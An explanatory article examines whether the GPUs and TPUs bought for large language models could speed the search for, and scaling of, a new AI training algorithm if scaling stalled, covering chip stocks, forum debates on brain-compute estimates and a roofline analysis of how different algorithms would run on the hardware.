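# Whether computing hardware built for large language models could be reused for new training algorithms if scaling stalls

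## What a stall in scaling would mean and what hardware it would leave

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them with more computing power, and companies have bought millions of chips to do this. If making the models bigger stopped producing worthwhile gains, the chips would remain. Some forecasters argue that researchers could then use them to look for a different approach to AI more cheaply, and to scale it up faster once they found it. How much the chips would help depends partly on what had stalled, because each kind of stall would leave a different stock of hardware.

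### How people make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In pretraining, the oldest stage, a program has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

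Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, does not change the model's parameters. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does, but OpenAI serves around a billion people. Inference used about half of the company's computing power in 2025, the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A model's architecture is the set of calculations it does and how the output of one feeds the next. Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that computes, for each word, how much weight to give the other words in the context. A training algorithm is the procedure for learning from data or experience, such as the predict-and-correct loop of pretraining. Researchers can change either without changing the other. They might keep the transformer and train it differently, or keep next-word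 prediction and replace the transformer. Researchers looking for a successor to today's models might well change both.

Compute is the computing power this takes. Researchers usually count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest known training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. An ordinary processor would take far too long to do that many operations. A GPU, a chip first made for graphics, does many similar calculations at once, which suits neural networks because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are specialised chips for the same job, which trade flexibility for speed or lower cost. A cluster is a large group of such chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model.

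### Scaling, and what can go wrong with it

Scaling means increasing compute to get a better model. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on scaling, uses the term for "the strategy of adding more GPUs to get more practically useful capabilities". A method that gets more out of the same chips is also progress, but it isn't scaling in this sense.

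Ord keeps apart scaling laws, the growth of training compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. Arguments about whether scaling has "hit a wall" tend to run them together. A scaling law is a measured relationship between compute and a model's error in predicting text, and for compute it has roughly this form:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With that exponent, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Ord gave the same figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%.

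Such a law could hold exactly whether developers raised their compute fourfold a year or hardly at all. It also doesn't determine how much the lower error is worth to customers. They pay for working software or a correct reading of a contract, and a tenfold increase in compute can come to improve these less than it once did, for instance because the best text has run out. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the usual example. OpenAI trained it with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing, according to the newsletter Transformer. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter that OpenAI itself probably thought it worse at coding than a model from its rival Anthropic. The model's prediction error may still have fallen as much as the scaling law implies, so these disappointments aren't evidence against the law.

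### Three events that people call a stall

In a returns stall, a tenfold increase in compute no longer makes large language models much more capable in practice, whether or not the scaling law still holds. The reuse argument concerns this kind of stall. The existing chips would remain, and deliveries would probably continue for a while, since companies order hardware and start building data centres well before they know how the next model will turn out.

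The clusters would also stay in use after a returns stall, because people would go on using the models that already worked. Epoch AI warned in 2026 that, if trends in demand and supply continued, a shortage of compute for running models was likely near. The stall would most clearly free the capacity that labs now use to train bigger language models and to run experiments towards them.

In a compute slowdown, by contrast, models still improve with extra compute, but money, power or chip production runs short, so the amount of compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes one way this could happen. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its share rose. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would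 hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from a base that was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

In a compute slowdown, the stock of chips would still grow, but more slowly. Extra compute would still improve language models, so every developer of them would want more chips. This would leave few chips for researchers with untested ideas, even though the total stock would be large.

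In an investment collapse, funders would withdraw, and owners of AI hardware would have to sell it or rent it out cheaply. Purchases would drop off, so the stock of chips would stop growing and begin to age. Much would then depend on how cheap the chips became and how long they lasted. Most of the sellers would be large technology companies rather than AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a lab went bankrupt, the chips it used would usually go back to an owner that had other customers.

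If returns from scaling stalled, investors might well pull out and cause a crash too. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), an essay on an effective altruism forum, expects a crash and would treat it as strong evidence that hopes for the technology were misplaced. That inference is shaky, because investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving if they paid or borrowed too much to build it. In that case, the cheap chips might simply go to people training more language models.

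### Where scaling stands in December 2026

Large language models are still improving fast, so a returns stall remains hypothetical. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the two years to the end of 2025 as over the two years before, even though headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead after reports that companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Both gave developers other ways to use their compute when pretraining disappointed.

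Signs from 2026 support this. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). Models also still have plenty of room to improve. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

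Growth in training compute is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run before GPT-6 Astra was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the known record has not quite doubled in fourteen months. This could reflect a real slowdown in the largest runs, but it could equally reflect missing data, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest and strongest. Spending on compute shows no sign of slowing, growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI.

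People who expect a stall argue that high-quality text is running out, that each further gain costs many times more than the last, and that chip production depends on a few suppliers, above all the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three makers of fast memory. Others doubt the method itself. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the age of scaling is over and that neural networks generalise inadequately from what they have learned. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, though that is a much higher bar than further useful progress. Ord's forecast is milder than a stall. He expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027, but allows that a new way of using compute may restore it.

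### How many chips there are

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real programs fall short of these maximum speeds by amounts that vary with the chip and the program, and the shortfall could be large for a new algorithm.

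By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to come online, or about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's database does not subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI thinks the error is small because most of the chips are so new.

The most recent estimates, from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), show that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find this slowdown statistically significant, and it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

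Those figures describe new sales. The raw compute of the whole stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, so the total a year later was probably around 30 million, a rough figure that combines two separate estimates. The 4.6-fold growth in the title is in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

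This stock would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising, because AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective annually. Buyers added some 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total to 20 million by the end of the year. If they had then frozen their budgets at the 2025 level, the stock would have reached about 37 million after one more year and 60 million after two, ignoring retirements. If investment had collapsed in mid-2026, the stock would have stopped at about 30 million, and a later collapse would leave more hardware.

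The stock also contains different kinds of chips. Nvidia's GPUs supplied a little over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and much of the remainder was Google's TPUs. The stock of these specialised chips is growing quickly. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that TPU shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. An algorithm that ran well only on GPUs would therefore have less usable hardware than the total suggests.

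### Searching for an idea and scaling it up

Researchers could use leftover compute at two stages of developing a new approach, each with different hardware demands. In the search stage, they try many ideas to find one that works. Each trial may be small, and the trials can run at the same time on chips in different buildings because they don't need to exchange data while they run. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had about that much compute or more at the end of 2025.

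In the scale-up phase, developers take an idea that works and train it with much more compute. Many chips have to work on the same model and keep exchanging results, so the size of the biggest clusters matters more than the world total. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take more than five months on 100,000 H100s, or a little over two weeks on a million.

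In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has reached the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s.

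## The argument that existing compute would speed up a new approach

Anyone who expects the chips left over from a stall in language models to bring a successor sooner relies on five premises:

1. The chips survive. They keep working, and their owners keep them powered and connected.
2. The chips become available to people working on a different approach.
3. The new algorithm runs reasonably well on them.
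4. Lack of compute was holding research back.
5. A better algorithm exists, and researchers can find it.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues confidently that if scaling stalled, the leading labs would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have for new approaches, and scaling would then resume. On this account, the labs already control the chips they would need, and one of their existing proposals contains the better algorithm. A reader of Astral Codex Ten agreed that labs won't search at full effort until scaling fails. But if so, nobody has tested most of those proposals at large scale, and "a few months" is a hopeful guess.

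### What searching and scaling up each need

Trials in the search phase can be small, so losing half the chips would hardly matter, and a program that reaches 5% of a chip's maximum speed can still show whether a new algorithm learns anything. But more chips would speed up the search only if a lack of compute was holding it back, and the search can succeed only if a workable new approach exists. If researchers were short of good ideas, or of salaries while they worked on them, more chips would mostly let them test the same ideas sooner.

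By the scale-up phase, somebody has found the algorithm, and the condition of the hardware matters much more because one model needs a whole large cluster at once. Poor fit also becomes expensive, since a program that runs at 5% of the chips' maximum speed needs eight times as many chips as one that runs at 40%. Scaling up also requires the algorithm to keep improving with more compute, a requirement the list leaves out. An algorithm that learned all it could on a hundred GPUs would gain nothing from a cluster of 700,000.

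### Where the idea of an overhang came from

A compute overhang is a stock of existing hardware that a newly found algorithm could use at once. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described one in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They imagined that computers kept getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. Whoever wrote it could then use the cheap computing power to run a great many copies straight away. Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one reason AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it.

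These authors were thinking of general progress in computers, and mainly of running a finished AI. The reuse argument is about chips that companies bought for one kind of model, and about using them to find and train a new system as well as run it, so more conditions must hold for it to be correct.

People have also used the overhang to argue for building powerful AI soon. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, discusses this argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. Most of the AI chips in use today were made after Altman wrote this.

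### A dispute about seven years

In October 2025 Byrnes took part in a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, had put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years at well under 0.1%. Under Bouchard's demanding definition, AGI must learn from as few examples as a person does and match people in reliability, adaptability and original ideas. Most of the post concerns the weaknesses of language models in 2025. But Bouchard also expected another approach to replace them eventually, and thought it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to working AGI within seven years, even if it were discovered soon.

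Compute was one of the reasons. Bouchard cited a common figure of 1 exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (FLOP per second), for the human brain, which was about the speed of each of the world's top three supercomputers at the time. An AI lab with a commercial product could build a machine that fast, but most researchers with a new, unproven idea could not. Later in the thread Bouchard added that money for unfashionable fundamental research is scarce, so the person who would write the key paper might well be stuck working on an ordinary chatbot. Bouchard therefore accepts that a lack of compute holds research back, but doubts that compute will reach the people with the new ideas.

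Byrnes answered by pointing to the rise of language models. In 2018 they were the subject of a paper or two that hardly anyone took seriously. Seven years later companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, researchers had posted some 40,000 papers about them, and the models could write proofs for olympiad mathematics problems. A forecast of this would have sounded absurd in 2018. Byrnes thought the next approach could develop even faster, because its developers would start with far more compute, better software and many people who know how to split a program across thousands of chips. He presumed that language models would have arrived years earlier if their developers had had these resources in 2018.

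The claim about compute can be checked with a rough calculation. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A million H100s running at 40% of that speed would get through GPT-4's operations in about 14 hours. Training would actually take longer, because the model has to learn from one batch of text before it goes on to the next. Still, OpenAI and its suppliers spent years working up to machines of the size that GPT-4 needed, and the developers of a new approach could skip those years, though they would still need time to work out what to build.

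Bouchard pointed out that the main software tools already existed in 2018. OpenAI built its first GPT model with TensorFlow, which Google had released in 2015. Byrnes said he meant how much such tools had improved. He gave the example of a feature added in 2023 to PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, that makes some programs run up to twice as fast.

A commenter called titotal then raised a more serious objection. Developers have presumably tuned most of these tools for the current kind of AI, which in this scenario has failed. Some of the work would carry over, titotal conceded, but other bottlenecks would appear. The commenter compared Byrnes's argument to saying in 2020 that language models would be quick to build because engineers had put so much work into optimising Google searches.

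Byrnes accepted the comparison and thought it helped his case. Between about 2010 and 2015, engineers built tools for big data and cloud computing, such as Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine, and Kubernetes, which manages such packages across many machines. He wrote that these tools helped when deep learning took off, though he claimed only that they made "more than zero difference". Bouchard agreed about general-purpose tools but doubted that PyTorch would be much use outside deep learning. He was unsure whether it would help with unfashionable ideas within deep learning.

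The two sides ended up fairly close on software. A new approach would be able to reuse more existing software the more it resembled today's neural networks, but nobody in the thread tried to estimate how many months the older tools had saved.

There was little evidence for or against the seven-year interval. Bouchard offered other intervals, including the 41 years Bouchard counted from the invention of backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. (Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each parameter in a network should change.) Another was Yann LeCun's guess that the plan for human-level AI he published in 2022 would take at least a decade and probably much more.

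Byrnes replied that these timelines start too early. Many approaches have been developing in obscure papers for years or decades, and he was talking about the time from the last obscure paper to a very powerful AI. The 41-year gap arguably supports him too, since AlexNet's developers used gaming GPUs that nobody could have bought in 1970. Bouchard conceded that the judgement was an intuition from watching the field, and Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to object to "less than 20%". This modest position leaves open how much of any speed-up would come from the chips.

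### Byrnes's case for needing very little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes goes well beyond what he argued on the forum. He predicts that language models will never become AGI and that a different learning algorithm will, one resembling that of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run roughly the same algorithm, which must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome. He guesses that researchers who understood it could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A single gaming GPU might do this in many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, ten H100s would need about two months, which is close enough given how rough these guesses are.

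If Byrnes is right, the giant clusters hardly matter, because university groups have had access to ten good GPUs for years. He wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that worries about a growing overhang would carry very little weight, since more than enough hardware was already in circulation. In that case, researchers still lack the right idea, and the leftover chips would speed up the search for it only a little.

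Byrnes explained why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had long carried a $1 million prize. He argued that such a proof might look elegant in hindsight and still take a great deal of work to find. He also expected language models to help find the new approach only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If they can contribute more, a stall would leave labs with capable models as well as chips, and labs could use the chips to run the models as researchers and to carry out the experiments they propose.

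Ryan, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, expected the large clusters to matter a good deal. Ryan argued that before anyone has an efficient version of a new algorithm, somebody will have a crude one that first works at enormous scale. It might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Progress would then depend on how fast developers could add compute, and they could add it quickly if the data centres built for language models were still available.

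If a lifetime's learning takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a figure another commenter has used, then a thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Amazon's in Indiana, could do that much computation in about 12 days at 40% of maximum speed.

Going much further by compute alone would be harder. Ryan expects each tenfold increase in compute at that point to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability, and he calls a system strongly superhuman at about 3 standard deviations above the best person. By these estimates, reaching that level would take about 300 times more compute, or about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take the Indiana site more than ten years. Existing clusters could produce a crude version very quickly, but its developers would then need better algorithms or many more chips to improve it much further.

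Byrnes answered that the crude stage would be short and unimpressive. A system that copied only some of the brain's tricks would do nothing that language models can't, so nobody would have a reason to use much compute on it. Another commenter found this implausible, because evolution built the brain in small steps that each had to be useful. A third replied that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece. This matters for reuse because big clusters give their owners a large advantage if half-finished versions work badly but improve with scale, and are of little help until the end if those versions don't work at all.

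Readers of the essay also asked whether GPUs would be useful for such an algorithm. Byrnes didn't think they would be the best possible chips, but expected them to work well enough once somebody had done the programming, which he thought would happen early, while the approach still looked unimportant. He noted that GPUs were originally designed for graphics and that people already run many algorithms other than neural networks on them. Another reader agreed that almost any approach could be translated into a form that suits GPUs or TPUs, but warned that researchers would have to think of doing it, and that this might delay them by years if the original version ran too slowly. The delay would come in the search phase, when most people assume that the fit between algorithm and hardware matters least.

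### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Estimates of how much compute an unknown algorithm would need often start from the brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do.

In one of his methods, Carlsmith counted the signals passing through the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. People usually quote 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as his central figure.

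Byrnes uses the same method but takes the low end at each step. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses and thinks 1 FLOP per signal is enough, because what a synapse does may come down to very simple logic. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks even that is too high, because a programmer who understood the algorithm wouldn't need to imitate nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He would therefore divide the estimate by about 100, though he admits he has not justified that number.

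He thinks there is a 75% chance that an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, is enough to run a human-level AI. His biggest source of doubt is that researchers might miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computation. In that case, the stock of chips would matter far more than he expects.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the post's count of signals but pointed out that very few synapses are active at any moment, and that GPUs handle such scattered work quite differently from the brain. A GPU might therefore need much more than one operation for each signal counted.

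Bouchard's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is 10,000 times Byrnes's figure and ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Bouchard called it a common figure but did not derive it, and stressed that nobody knows the real one. About 2,500 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would supply 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is far more than most university groups could obtain, but less than 0.01% of the world's stock.

### Counting lifetime-sized training runs

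These figures are for running a brain-like system. A comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests a simple estimate for training one, made by multiplying the running figure by about a billion seconds, or 31 years, as if the system had to learn for as long as a person does.

A million H100-equivalents, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. The table divides this total by the compute needed for 30 years of learning under each estimate. The last column multiplies the result by 30 because the world stock is about 30 million H100-equivalents.

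| Estimate | Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Runs a year, 1 million H100-equivalents | Runs a year, whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 million | 40 million |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 9.5 × 10²² | 130,000 | 4 million |
| Forum commenter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 42,000 | 1.3 million |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | 13,000 | 400,000 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 130 | 4,000 |
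| Bouchard | 10¹⁸ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 13 | 400 |

With 42,000 runs a year, a lab could test nearly every idea its researchers had in a full-length run and repeat the promising ones. With only 13, it would have to choose each run as carefully as labs now choose their largest training runs. A run in the bottom row takes about as much compute as GPT-6 Astra did. The whole stock would allow 400 such runs, but only if every owner stopped using its hardware for anything else.

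The commenter who used 3 × 10²³ FLOP estimated that such a run would cost roughly $200,000. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit speed would need about 208,000 hours, which would cost about $420,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. Getting down to $200,000 would require a rent of about $1 an hour, or an algorithm that worked with 8-bit numbers and so ran twice as fast. In early 2023, when Byrnes noted that eight A100s (the H100's predecessor) together rented for just under $10 an hour, the same run would have cost about $800,000.

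The commenter also expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. If chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, $200,000 would fall only to about $54,000, though a collapse in investment could lower rental prices faster. At $2 an hour, one run at Bouchard's figure would cost about $1.3 billion.

All the counts depend on the assumption that a system learns for about as long as a person does, which may be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* points out that there is no obvious way to get from the compute that runs a system to the compute that trains it. Byrnes notes that a 20-year-old engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation growing up as it does in one year of work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested a ratio of several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. At a ratio of 300 million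 and Byrnes's own figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a single training run would need about 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take the whole world stock about two and a half years.

A newborn's brain also starts with settings that evolved over a very long time. Byrnes thinks a small team could find suitable ones by trial and error, but each trial might be a full run, so being able to do many runs would help most here. If the algorithm had to go through its experience in order, at roughly human speed, a run would take decades however many chips were available. A count of FLOP also leaves out memory. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's 2023 essay, thought that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it would need, while Byrnes expected it to take one.

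Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on forecasting AI from biology, raises a further objection to the low estimates. She argues that if a lifetime's worth of compute were roughly enough, there would be a substantial chance that developers could already have trained a transformative AI with less compute than the largest training run of 2019. That run used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Byrnes quotes this objection in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* and replies that the brain's algorithm is a different kind from deep learning, so past runs provide little evidence about it.

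That reply defends his estimate, but it implies that compute has been sufficient since at least 2019 and that researchers have lacked the algorithm. The growth in compute since then has only increased the number of attempts they could make. A run of that size was the largest in the world in 2019, and one large lab could now do more than 100,000 a year. The extra runs would speed up the search a great deal if researchers had thousands of different ideas that each needed a full-length run, but very little if they had only a few.

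## What chip and cluster design predicts about fit

The estimate of 42,000 lifetime-length training runs a year on a million H100-equivalents assumes that programs reach 40% of the chips' maximum speed. Developers tune language models to get near that figure, but another algorithm might reach only 4%, or 0.4%. We can't time an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but a chip's design limits how fast a given kind of program can run, and we can estimate that limit from a few facts about the program.

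### How a GPU works

A GPU contains many copies of a small processor, called a streaming multiprocessor, that share the same fast memory. The A100 has 108. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes two kinds of calculating unit in each one. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply small blocks of numbers, such as four-by-four grids. General-purpose units handle other calculations, such as adding two lists of numbers.

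The H100's matrix units are much faster than its general-purpose ones. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who used to work on Microsoft's AI clusters, lists their maximum speeds for 16-bit numbers as 989 and 134 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), respectively. An algorithm without matrix multiplication therefore loses at least 86% of the chip's maximum 16-bit speed.

Neither kind of unit can work on a number until it arrives from memory. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. The matrix units can do about 590 operations in the time one number takes to arrive, so a program runs fast only if it uses each number many times.

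GPUs also run threads in lockstep, which can slow programs with many branches. A thread is one sequence of instructions, and the chip handles threads in groups of 32, fetching a single instruction for the whole group. If some threads in a group take one branch and the rest take another, the chip may have to run both branches in turn while part of the group waits. In the worst case the program runs 32 times slower, according to LSU's lecture notes, *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6*. Newer GPUs have more freedom in how they schedule the branches, but Modal's *GPU Glossary* notes that splitting a group this way still reduces efficiency.

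Finally, the chip needs many threads to stay busy, because it covers delays by switching to other threads while one waits. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 calculations on them. The program rarely accesses memory, but almost the whole chip sits idle because there is only one thread.

### The roofline rule

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the trade-off between calculation and memory into one line:

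attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves from memory. As intensity increases, the program's maximum speed rises while memory bandwidth is the limit, then levels off at the chip's peak calculation speed. It levels off where intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth.

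For the H100, NVIDIA's data sheet gives 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth and 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format. The second figure carries an asterisk. It assumes sparsity, meaning that the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page confirms that the value halves without it. So an ordinary program needs

989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

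to run at full speed.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector (a single list of numbers) falls far short of that. For each 2-byte number it reads from the matrix, the chip does one multiplication and one addition. That is 1 FLOP per byte, so the speed can't exceed 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.34% of the peak.

A chip does more arithmetic per byte read from memory when it multiplies a matrix by many vectors at once, because it can use each matrix entry for all of them. The number of inputs processed together is called the batch size. In an example from NVIDIA, a network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 1 FLOP per byte with a batch size of 1 and 315 with a batch size of 512. On an H100, the first would run at 0.3% of peak speed, while the second could reach full speed. For a layer 8,192 numbers wide, the formula in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* implies that a batch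 size of about 320 is enough to reach full speed.

Transformers get large batches easily because they process all the words of a passage together in training, and each word counts as a separate input. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (Anthony, Hatef and colleagues, 2024) found that matrix multiplication took 68% of the running time in medium-sized transformers and 95% in large ones. Transformers still lose time when their dimensions don't divide evenly among the chip's units, and models with similar numbers of parameters differed in speed by up to 39%. Several projects had copied the dimensions of one GPT-3 model that would have trained almost 20% faster with minor changes. Researchers missed these speedups even in a familiar architecture they had spent heavily on, so the first version of an unfamiliar one would probably run well below the speed it could reach.

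Systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's current chip, earned $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia gives Rubin's speed as 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and its bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, so a program needs 208 FLOP per byte to reach full speed, slightly less than on the H100. A matrix-vector product reaches 0.48% of peak. But Nvidia has put most of the new speed into NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which the chip can train at 35,000 TFLOP/s. Reaching that speed takes about 1,820 FLOP per byte. A matrix-vector product in NVFP4 does about 4 FLOP per byte, four times as many as in BF16 because each number is a quarter of the size, so it reaches 0.2% of peak.

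A program can run usefully fast even at a small fraction of a chip's peak speed. Rubin's memory has 5.7 times the bandwidth of the H100's, so a program limited by memory bandwidth could run up to 5.7 times as fast on Rubin. Manufacturers have a reason to keep improving memory because chatbots write their answers one word at a time, which is a batch of one for each user. Providers make larger batches by processing many users' requests together, but a new algorithm with small batches would still benefit from whatever bandwidth they had bought.

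### Ceilings for different kinds of algorithm

The ceilings below are deduced rather than measured. They follow from the H100's specifications for 16-bit numbers, except for the sparse row's intensity, which comes from Williams and colleagues. Real programs would fall short of these ceilings.

| Kind of algorithm | Demands on the chip | Ceiling, share of peak | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
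| Dense networks with large batches | Big matrix multiplications | About 100% | Nothing needed |
| Recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward step by step | Each step waits for the last, so the batch is the number of sequences | 0.3% for one sequence, 21% for 64 | More sequences, or a redesign that handles the steps together |
| Sparse networks, one input at a time | Scattered reads, 0.17–0.25 FLOP per byte | 0.06–0.08% | Grouping connections into dense blocks |
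| Branching programs | No matrix units, and threads that diverge | 14% without divergence, 0.4% at worst | Sorting the work so that neighbouring threads do the same thing |
| Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses | About one addition for each scattered read | Under 0.2% | Calculating every unit at every moment in dense form |
| Evolutionary search, which varies the best of many candidates | Separate parameters for each candidate | 0.3% with one test case at a time, up to 100% with hundreds | Testing each candidate on many cases together |
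| Symbolic search through logical steps or moves | Branching, with few decimal calculations | Near zero on the matrix units | A neural network that judges many positions at once |
| Learning from one stream of experience | A batch of one | 0.3% | Many copies with shared parameters |

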